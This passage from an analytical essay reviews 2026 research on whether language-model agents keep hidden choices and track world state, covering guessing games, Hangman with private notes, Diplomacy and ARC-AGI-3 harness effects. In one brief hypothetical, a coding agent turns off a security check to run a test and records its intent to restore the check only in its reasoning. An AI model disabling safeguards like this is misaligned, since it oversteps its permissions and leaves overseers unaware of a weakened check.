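The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Its rates for the other seven numbers came to 15.5% together, so the sum was

0.605 + 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.155 = 1.085.

With 200 runs per number, chance alone could explain a difference of this size from one. Most of the 17 models were much further off:

| Sum | Models |
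|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 0.2 to 0.65 | o3-mini (0.205), Llama 3.1 70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.64) |
| 0.98 to 1.2 | Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), GPT-4o from August 2024 (1.085), Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) |

(The published figure for o1-mini is −0.005, which must be a mistake, since probabilities can't add up to less than zero.)

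A model with a sum near zero denies having chosen any of the numbers, including one it might have chosen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model is instead estimating whether each guess is likely to be right, and a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong.

A sum near one doesn't show that a model has chosen a number. A player with no number who says yes at random one time in ten would also get a sum of one. GPT-4o's result looks like a coincidence of this kind, because the sum changed greatly with the range of numbers. The sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. With only 1 and 2 to choose from, GPT-4o said no to both.

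### Contradictions when the model knows the secret

In a second game, the researchers asked the model to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. They had a list of 60 objects, ranked by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. They asked up to 250 questions per game and stopped when no object on the list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

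A player who remembers the object has to make only one comparison per question. A player without an object has to check each answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the contradictions mainly to the missing object. They tested this by giving GPT-4o the rankings, its object at every step, or both:

| What GPT-4o was given | Mean questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
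|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| The rankings | 55.3 | 3% |
| Its object | 68.3 | 21% |
| Its object and the rankings | 87.8 | 27.5% |

When GPT-4o had the rankings, naming the object raised the pass rate from 3% to 27.5%, so the missing object explains some of the failures. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in almost three quarters of the games where it had both. It had nothing left to remember in those games, so the failures must come from something else, such as mistakes in comparing objects. If mistakes are independent, even a rate of about one fatal mistake per 200 questions is enough to lower the pass rate to 27.5%.

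Models can also pass a test of this kind without keeping an unwritten state. Huang's group adapted a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, repeats the list, moves some of the numbers around, sets one aside, and discards others until one is left. The procedure guarantees that the last number matches the one set aside, whatever the four numbers were. Without written reasoning, the models named a matching pair in at most 26% of 150 attempts, and most in fewer than 6%. GPT-4.1 often refused to play because the prompt contained no numbers. Among the models trained to reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every attempt, o3-mini in 97%, and o4-mini in 36%.

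DeepSeek-R1 may not have stored any numbers while the user was giving the instructions. It could have chosen four numbers when the final question arrived, carried out the whole procedure in its reasoning, and reported the result.

### Later models and the appearance of drift

The models in these games date from 2024 and early 2025, and some later ones do no better. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten options and answer another model's yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which option it had chosen. When the options were numbers, the reply changed in 17% of turns for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning made the replies less stable for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and more stable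 for Claude.

Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal belief about its target. Shkolnikov objects that the model may never have had a target, because each question can prompt a new choice. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 gave similarly unstable answers when the text did not state a choice, but the drift almost disappeared when it did.

Luo's group reduced the instability by training Qwen2.5-14B to keep its later answers close to its first one. The share of turns on which the answer changed fell from 37% to 14%, though about 95% of conversations still contained at least one change. The training gave the model no place to store a secret, but it may have taught the model to work out the same choice from the opening text more reliably.

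In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) tested ChatGPT Voice, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-Live model. In November 2026 they played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT as the host. The host chooses a five-digit number without repeated digits, then says after each guess how many digits are in the right place and how many belong in a different place. ChatGPT said in every game that it had chosen a number, but by the seventh turn at the latest, no number fitted all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers' program guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT said in one game that it had forgotten. In each of the other four, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers.

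A host that hasn't chosen a number can avoid all such contradictions. Before each reply, it can pick any number that fits its earlier answers and score the new guess against that number. In simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against such a host, the same as against an honest one. Consistent answers therefore can't show that a host chose a number at the start. But the host has to do this on every turn. A simulated host that did it on 95% of turns and ignored its earlier answers on the rest contradicted itself in 12% of games.

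ChatGPT's contradictions show that it had not kept a number and could not reliably work out which answers were still possible. The second failure may be less common in models that reason at length before replying. Five games are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

### Hangman with private notes

A model can choose a secret in its written reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning stays in its context. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Gemini 3 hosted in November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini chose the word GALAXY. It then displayed six blanks. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the word in the next summary was JUNGLE, and Gemini answered no. Some interfaces discard reasoning between turns, which would leave only the six blanks in context, and both words fit them.

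Baldelli and colleagues state this as a theorem. They argue that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot both leave its secret undetermined by that conversation and always answer consistently with a fixed secret. If the conversation fits both GALAXY and JUNGLE, the agent will say the word contains an A with the same probability whichever word it chose earlier, but this is true only of GALAXY.

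The proof assumes that the agent could have chosen either word after the same text. An agent that always chose "planet" could answer every question correctly without storing anything, and the user would still have to guess. GPT-OSS 120B, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, did have a strong preference for "planet". The theorem therefore rules out keeping a choice that varies between identical conversations, but not every secret.

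To test whether the model kept a fixed secret word, the researchers let a program guess four letters and then split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. The model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the rest, and had not revealed the word before the split. This test is stricter than adding up probabilities from separate games, because all the questions refer to the same point in one conversation.

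The researchers compared several ways of giving the model a memory. Four existing systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) stored and retrieved information from the conversation. Another design kept all the model's earlier reasoning in its context. The researchers' own designs gave the model a short private note that the user could not see. In one, the model decided when to update the note. In the other, a separate call to the model updated it after every reply, using the reasoning from that turn. The table shows the share of 50 Hangman games that each model passed, with the versions of the note that the model rewrote in full:

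| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Conversation and retrieved memories | 0–6% | 6–14% | 2–6% | 2–8% |
| Conversation and all earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Conversation and a note updated when the model chose | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Conversation and a note updated after every reply | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

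The retrieval systems didn't help because they saved details like the user's guesses and the rules of the game, not the word the model had chosen in its reasoning. The private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Changing the number of guesses before the split made little difference for GPT-OSS 120B.

Notes were less reliable in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. With a note updated after every reply, the pass rate rose from 26% to 96% for GPT-OSS 120B and from 14% to 56% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 32B improved only from 12% to 18%, but it often revealed the illness during the conversation, so not all of its failures were due to memory.

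Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program, rather than the model, choose the number, store it, and calculate the reply to each guess. The program would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the number at the start, so that the user could check afterwards that the number had not changed. This design would prevent the kind of mistake that GPT-4o made even when it had access to its object.

Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning and external memory as workarounds, and compare them to using a calculator in an arithmetic test. This is fair if the question is what the network can hold without writing. But an agent includes the loop around the network, and a private note is as much a part of its state as the rest of its context. The poor results when models had only the conversation show what happens when an agent has nowhere to record a choice. We can learn little from them about whether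 an agent can track a file or an order, because the record usually contains the events that determine its state.

An agent can also lose its plans this way. Suppose a coding agent turns off a security check to run a test and decides, only in its reasoning, to turn the check back on afterwards. If the program then discards that reasoning, the record still shows that the check is off, but not that the agent meant to turn it back on.

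## Tests of whether agents know what changed and why

An agent that runs an online shop may know that an order is paid without knowing what would happen if it marked the order as shipped, or whether the payment caused the shipment. Completing a sale doesn't show which of these the agent knows. Several groups have therefore run agents in artificial worlds whose true state a program can look up at any time. They tested separately what the agents know about the present, what they can predict, and whether they understand how events depend on one another.

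### Completing tasks and answering questions

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Task2Quiz, a test built from text games. An agent does a set of chores and then answers questions about the place. The test has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The smallest worlds have three to five rooms, and the largest have up to 20 rooms and 32 objects. A program chose the tasks so that an agent completing all of them would encounter every room and object it could reach. The same software holds a full list of facts about each world, so it can mark the answers without a human or a language model as judge.

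The table gives percentages for agents without a separate memory system. The last five columns show the share of correct answers for each kind of question. "Properties" covers whether a door or container is open, closed or locked.

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Locations | Connections | Directions | Matching keys | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
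| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but answered fewer quiz questions correctly. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score changed much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment.

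The scoring weakens this conclusion. For each question, the software checks whether the agent had a chance to learn the answer, for example by entering the kitchen. If it did not, the agent gets a point for answering "non-answerable". An agent that explores less therefore faces more non-answerable questions, which may be easier. Suppose one agent has been everywhere and answers 55 of 100 questions correctly. Another has seen the evidence for only 50 questions and gets 22 of them right, but it correctly answers "non-answerable" to 40 of the other 50. The second agent scores higher, with 62 points to 55, although it knows much less about the world.

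Qwen3-32B's lead over GPT-5.1 fits this pattern. The lead is 18 percentage points for connections and 13 for directions, but less than one point for locations and for matching keys. Liu and colleagues found that models often scored on connections and directions by answering "non-answerable". Qwen3-32B completed only a third of its tasks, so it had probably also seen less of its worlds. The result therefore doesn't show that it knew them better, and GLM-4.6's steady quiz score could have the same cause. A fairer comparison would use only questions for which both agents had seen the evidence.

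Every combination of model and memory system scored low on properties, between 27% and 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of exploration, since an agent can discover that a box is locked only by trying to open it. But the models also did badly on property questions when they had seen the evidence, which a lack of exploration can't explain. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because the questions are about the game's initial state. An agent that has unlocked a box and correctly remembers it as open must answer that it was locked. For the same reason, the quiz tests knowledge of a fixed layout more than the ability to track changes.

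Liu and colleagues also tried three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem, with the three open models. Every memory system lowered task completion. DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate, for example, fell from 64% to between 43% and 54%. Quiz scores were also usually higher with the full history, although A-Mem was slightly ahead for Qwen3-32B (60.3% against 58.6%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (54.6% against 54.3%). These small gains may again reflect less exploration, since the agents with A-Mem completed fewer tasks. The researchers suspect that the memory systems lose details of the environment when they condense the history, much as the systems in the Hangman experiment failed to save the secret word.

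### When every event happens but the order is wrong

*World Agent* (September 2026) tests whether models can keep up with a changing world. The model reads a story in instalments, without playing a character in it, and uses tools to record every event in a database, including steps that the story only implies. The 31 stories range from disaster rescue to manufacturing. The software rejects entries with an invalid form, but it doesn't add missing events or block events whose preconditions haven't been met.

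The completion score is the share of required items the model got right. Most are events, but some are objects or rules the model had to create, or prohibitions it had to respect. The relation score is the share of required relations between events that hold. For a causal relation, every cause must end before its effect begins. Other relations require one event to precede another, or two events to happen at the same time.

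The paper describes a courier who brings a card to a gate, where a guard uses it to open the gate. Suppose a model enters the events like this:

| Step | Event entered |
|---|---|
| 1 | The courier reaches the gate |
| 2 | The guard reaches the gate |
| 3 | The guard opens the gate with the card |
| 4 | The courier hands the card to the guard |

All four events have happened and the final state is correct, with the gate open and the card in the guard's hands. If these are the only required items, completion is 4/4. But the guard used the card before receiving it. If the two required relations are that both arrivals precede the handover and that the handover precedes the opening, the relation score is 1/2. Entering the handover and the opening in the same step would also fail the second relation, because the software treats events in one step as simultaneous.

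Eight models worked through the same nine stories. The last column of the table is not a published result but a rough check on what the relation scores mean:

| Model | Completion | Relations | Completion squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.813 | 0.738 | 0.661 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.540 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.744 | 0.580 | 0.554 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.752 | 0.574 | 0.566 |
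| Kimi K3 | 0.709 | 0.546 | 0.503 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.734 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.692 | 0.516 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.496 |

The researchers attribute the differences in relation scores to how well models get order and causality right, but a relation also fails if any of its events is missing. If a model enters each event independently with probability p, it enters both events of a pair with probability p². A model that left out events but never put any in the wrong order would therefore score about p², the figure in the last column. All eight models scored at least that much, so missing events alone could explain why relation scores are lower than completion scores. This check is rough because completion also counts things other than events, omissions may cluster, and some relations involve more than two events. Measuring ordering mistakes would require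 counting only relations whose events were all present.

The same problem affects the most striking result, the drop in the share of causal relations that held. In the easy version of each story, the model starts with all the object types, objects and rules it needs. In the hard version it has to write the rules, and in the extreme version it starts with only a map. The average share fell from 0.683 in the easy version to 0.356 in the extreme one, the steepest fall of the six components measured. But a model that entered each event only 60% of the time would satisfy about 36% of two-event relations even if it never confused their order.

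Even a perfect causal score would not show that a model knew why anything happened. The story writers decided in advance which events cause which, and a program checks only that the events are present and in the right order. A model could satisfy many of these relations by following the story's order. The test can show whether a model respects dependencies when it records events, but not whether it could have discovered them.

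The scores also depend on a language model that judges which database entries count as which events, and it may make mistakes. The researchers saved its judgements so that others can check them. They tested five of the eight models only on the nine stories in the table, which they had chosen partly because the other three models differed on them. Most of the models were smaller, faster versions, and none was a Claude model, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

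### Predicting with and without feedback

The other part of *World Agent* tests prediction in six simulated worlds, including a leaking space station and a town on the eve of an outbreak. The model predicts which facts will change and what their new values will be, and a program compares its predictions with the simulation. The score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predicted changes + actual changes).

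If ten facts about the space station change and the model predicts eight changes, six of them exactly right, the score is 12/18, or 0.67.

In the unaided version, the model receives the starting state and predicts one stretch of 48 time units after another, without learning what happened. With detailed rules for how the world changes, five of the eight models scored between 0.56 and 0.72, and the other three between 0.24 and 0.44. With only a general description of the processes, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15. They were better at predicting which rules would take effect, scoring 0.28 to 0.50, so a model could predict that the oxygen level would fall but not what it would fall to.

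The researchers take the gap as evidence that models depend on the text of the rules and have not mastered how the worlds work. But nobody could calculate how fast an imaginary space station leaks without being given the rate or any measurements. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the condition without detailed rules partly tests prior knowledge and guessing. The scores with detailed rules are better evidence of whether a model can apply rules it has.

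Unaided predictions became less accurate as they went further into the future. The average score fell from 0.68 to 0.44 with detailed rules and from 0.27 to 0.04 without them. In another version, the model controlled one character, predicted everything that would change before its next decision, and then saw the true state. Without detailed rules, its score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39.

Feedback has this effect because it replaces the model's estimate of the state with the true one before the next prediction. If f̂ is the model's approximation of the update rule and ŝ its estimate of the state, the two versions are

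unaided: ŝ_t = f̂(ŝ_{t−1}, x_t)

with feedback: ŝ_t = f̂(s_{t−1}, x_t).

Suppose the model predicts a fact correctly 95% of the time when it starts from the correct value, and never when it starts from a wrong one. After ten predictions without feedback, the fact is correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With feedback, the model starts each prediction from the correct value, so its accuracy stays at 95%. The nearly flat curve therefore shows that the model's single updates stayed about equally accurate. It doesn't show that the model kept track of the state, because the simulation did that. Feedback can also supply information that the description left out. For example, an agent that sees the oxygen level before and after an hour can work out the rate of the leak.

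Many agents get such feedback from the output of their commands, so unaided prediction matters mainly when they plan far ahead or when checking takes a lot of resources.

Before each action, the models also proposed a plan and predicted how the world would look 48 time units later. These forecasts scored only about 0.15 on average, and the best score, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 0.225. They may have been harder because the models had to work out the combined effects of several planned actions. Each forecast started from the true state, so errors carried over from earlier predictions can't explain the low scores. The length of time alone can't explain them either, since unaided predictions also covered 48 units at a time and began at 0.68 when the model had detailed rules.

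### Finding the rules by experiment

Agents also have to work with systems whose rules nobody has written down. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can discover such rules by giving them hidden machines to identify. Each machine has a few states and reads a word made of the letters a and b. Each letter determines the machine's next state, and the state after the last letter determines whether it accepts or rejects the word. For example, a lock that each a toggles and each b leaves unchanged is a two-state machine. The agent has to find the update rule, the f in s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t).

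The agent can query whether the hidden machine accepts a particular word, or propose a complete machine. If the proposal is wrong, the agent gets a word on which the two machines disagree. In one test, the hidden machine accepted exactly the words that contain a b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed a machine that accepts nothing and got back "bba", which the hidden machine accepts. It then proposed one that accepts everything and got back "aaa", which the hidden machine rejects. Its third proposal was right. Two classical algorithms for this problem, L* and TTT, needed six and nine queries.

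Larger machines were much harder. The researchers tested six models on 80 machines with two to nine states and allowed them twice as many queries as the better of the two algorithms needed. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 85% of the machines, and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned in writing only at some steps, found 15%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B found none with four or more states. With eight or nine states, no model found more than 25%, while both algorithms found them all. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at that size, it used about 46% more queries than TTT.

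A machine with nine states and two letters has only 18 transitions, so the agents did not fail because it was too long to write down. To find out what went wrong, Menaged and colleagues took the answers each unsuccessful agent had collected and gave them to three programs that infer machines from fixed data. If any program found the right machine, the agent had enough evidence but had drawn the wrong conclusion. If none did, the researchers assumed that the agent had asked the wrong questions. All six models failed in both ways, but poor questions accounted for more of the weaker models' failures.

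Agents also wasted more queries as their records grew, by repeating earlier questions or proposing machines that earlier answers had ruled out. After about 60 steps, roughly a fifth of the queries from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, were wasted in this way. The earlier answers were all in its context, but the agent had failed to check its new ideas against them.

The design probably made such mistakes more likely, because the program kept the queries, answers and proposed machines but removed the model's written reasoning after every step. An agent that had worked out half of the machine had to redo that work on the next turn unless it had already submitted the result as a proposal. Keeping the reasoning or a short private note made a large difference in the Hangman games and might help here too.

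The comparison with L* and TTT is also demanding, because both are exact methods designed for this one problem and the researchers based the query limit on how many queries these algorithms needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate across all machines rose from 0% to 55% when the limit went from that number to twice that number, so it might have solved more machines with a higher limit. A coding agent could also implement and run L*, but the agents in this test had no tools except the two kinds of query. The results show how well models can infer rules by reasoning over a record, which is a narrower ability than finding the rules with all the tools an agent may have.

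### When other people act as well

The hidden machines change only when the agent gives them a letter. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined worlds where other people act at the same time. One is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and fixed rules resolve all the orders together. The other is Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of future events.

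To predict what follows its action, an agent in such a world has to know both how the world responds and what everybody else will do. The researchers write this as

P(O | H, A) = Σ_B P(B | H, A) × P(O | H, A, B),

where O is what the agent observes next, H is the record so far, A is the agent's own action, and B is everyone else's actions. The sum runs over all the combinations of actions that the others might take. P(O | H, A, B) depends on the rules of the game, and P(B | H, A) on the other players.

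To separate these two kinds of knowledge, one test had models predict the next Diplomacy board, once with all players' orders and once with only the agent's own. The table shows how often the whole predicted board was correct. In movement phases, players' orders can block or support one another, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

| Predictor | All orders given | Own orders only | Movement phases, all orders | Movement phases, own orders |
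|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on game records | 59.7% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Program that assumes every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

GPT-6-Sol's score of 40.5% understates how well it did, because a single misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong. Its F1 score for individual units was 0.963. It also had no map or list of legal orders, and it ran at low reasoning effort.

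A system that applies the rules perfectly also does badly when the other players' orders are missing, so the drop need not reflect poor knowledge of the game. The researchers combined the real game engine with DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players. This system predicted 24.7% of all boards correctly, but only 0.1% of those after movement phases, because guessing exactly what six people will order is nearly impossible. With more training data, Qwen3-1.7B reached 88.4% when it had all the orders, but only 25.4% when it had just its own.

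The difference was smaller on Polymarket, where the models predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time with all traders' orders and 60.2% with only the agent's. In many test cases the agent had placed a large order, which may itself have determined how the price moved.

Errors also built up over several phases of Diplomacy, as they did in the unaided predictions in *World Agent*. At the fifth step, when GPT-6-Sol was given all orders, its F1 score was 0.964 if it started from the true board and 0.834 if it started from its own last prediction. When it was given only the agent's orders, the scores were 0.866 and 0.539.

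A coding agent that shares a project with other people faces the same uncertainty. If it checks the files before acting, it can see earlier changes, but not a change that a colleague makes while it is acting.

### Actions that nobody took

*World Agent* also tests counterfactuals. It replaces the model's latest action with a different legal one and asks which facts about the world would be different. The simulation computes the answer, repeating any later actions unchanged.

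The models' F1 scores on these counterfactual questions ranged from 0.232 for GLM 5.3 to 0.593 for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3's score comes from a single set of runs. Counterfactual scores did not closely follow scores for ordinary prediction with feedback. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.494 on prediction and 0.323 on counterfactuals, while Qwen-3.8 Flash scored 0.414 and 0.423. Models can therefore be better at predicting what will happen next than at identifying what difference an action made. But a model that applied the rules without error would answer both kinds of question perfectly. A counterfactual answer requires comparing two courses of events, and an imperfect model can make a mistake in either.

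Ni and colleagues ran a similar test in Diplomacy by giving the agent new orders and computing the result with the game engine. Sometimes the new orders lead to exactly the same board as the old ones, for example because other units block the army whichever way it goes. A model that understands what depends on the agent's order should then predict no difference. The table shows how often models wrongly predicted one:

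| Model | Own orders only | All orders given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 45.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on game records | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 59.6% | 29.4% |

When the trained Qwen models are given only the agent's orders, they have to predict what the other players will do, and those predictions may change when the agent's orders change. This would be a mistake, because the players write their orders secretly and at the same time, so changing one player's orders can't affect the others' in that phase. In the game records, however, a player's orders are evidence of what the others will do, since everyone is responding to the same situation. A model trained on those records can therefore treat evidence as a cause, as in the game with the prize and the frog. When the Qwen models were given everyone's orders, they no longer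 had to predict the other players' orders, and their error rate fell by a third to a half.

The GPT-6 models got worse when given all the orders, which this explanation can't account for. With only the agent's orders, they may have left most other units in place, so that their two predictions tended to agree. With all the orders, they had much more to work out, and a mistake about one unit may have been enough to make the predictions differ.

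Mistakes like these matter when an agent uses a model to try out its plans. Ni and colleagues had DipNet control a player for ten phases, either in the real game engine or in a language model that simulated the game. A plan succeeded if the player ended with at least as many supply centres (the places players compete for) as it started with. The researchers then replayed the orders from the simulated games in the real engine.

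When the language model had to generate the opponents' orders, players succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6-Sol and the trained Qwen models than in the real engine. But when the researchers replayed the players' orders from those simulations in the real engine, the plans succeeded far less often than plans made there. Replayed plans did worse than plans made in the real engine even when the model had been given everyone's orders during the simulation. Part of the loss may come from the replay itself, because the player had to keep to its old orders after the real game diverged from the simulation. An agent that reconsidered its plan after every phase could recover from some of these differences.

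Choosing the plan with the best predicted result also favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be one supply centre too high or one too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or more than 99.9%, and the agent will then choose an overrated plan. In the experiment, the agent chose among up to ten candidate actions at each movement phase, using predictions from a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 recorded transitions. When the model was given only the agent's orders, adding candidates raised the predicted gain in supply centres but hardly changed the actual gain. When the same model was given all the players' orders, the agent gained nearly as much as it did when it chose using the real engine.

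## What long agent runs show

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent that loses track of what it has changed should fail at such long tasks, because each step builds on earlier ones. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models had to handle changing duties over nine simulated hours while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 other models completed less than 20%.

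Anyone who thinks that agents have no usable account of their surroundings has to explain such results. Suppose a job takes 300 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. If the agent makes a mistake at any given step with probability e, and notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, it finishes the job with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))³⁰⁰.

An agent that never repairs its mistakes can finish half of its jobs only if it makes a mistake on no more than about one step in 430, while an agent that repairs nine mistakes out of ten can make one every 43 steps and finish as many. Losing track of the state is one kind of mistake, so an agent that succeeds at long jobs must either seldom lose track or usually notice in time to recover.

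A coding agent may not need much memory to find out the current state in time, because it can reread its files and rerun its tests. Games can also supply the state. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But the game shows the player's cards and health on every turn, so winning depends more on planning than on memory.

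### The same model with and without its past

ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence, because researchers have tested the same model on it with access to different amounts of its own history. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. It consists of 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, not just on how many games it wins.

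OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the program that runs the loop around the model. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each change, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

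OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the foundation then found an even larger gap with OpenAI's next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model has to decide what to preserve in visible notes, with one that keeps its private reasoning and summarises long histories. The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much it should reason:

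| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning helped a great deal under the standard harness but hardly at all under the other one. This makes sense if a model that has lost its earlier thinking must work out the game again from its notes before each move, because thinking longer would then partly replace what it lost. This doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the bottom row, most of the gain must come from how the program handled the history rather than from private reasoning, unless the "none" setting leaves some reasoning on. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation revised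 five of its metrics after the launch, so the smaller differences may be less reliable.

The title of Constantin's article is only partly right, because a harness can preserve what a model has worked out but can't infer the rules of the game for it. With reasoning kept and history summarised, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%. They played different sets of games, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

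Newer models' scores still depend on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its reasoning from move to move and 70.3% under the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% under the same two conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score under the standard harness, at 81.2%.

Each model had the same weights under both harnesses, so the drop fits the argument from architecture, which holds that the network can't carry information from one step to the next once the program has removed it from the context. But these scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that a language-model agent can't form a world model at all. When its history stayed in context, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, even though nobody had told it the rules of the games.

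### A state written in notes and programs

Astra's visible notes show some of what it tracked. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes list where to click to rotate or lengthen a mechanism, and in what order to make several changes. The notes thus describe both the current state and the effects of actions.

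The foundation also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program for navigation and added others for combat and for the guards' moving patrols. Another program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what the game showed. At least part of the update rule f therefore exists as code that a person can read, so the agent is working like Bea, whatever its hidden states contain. An approach like Carl's also works well. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the foundation's paper contest by giving a model its complete history and letting it search that record with code.

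Gary Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds them explicitly, but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. Results from the games can't settle that. ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, so a rule that Astra has worked out correctly will keep working, which isn't guaranteed in an office.

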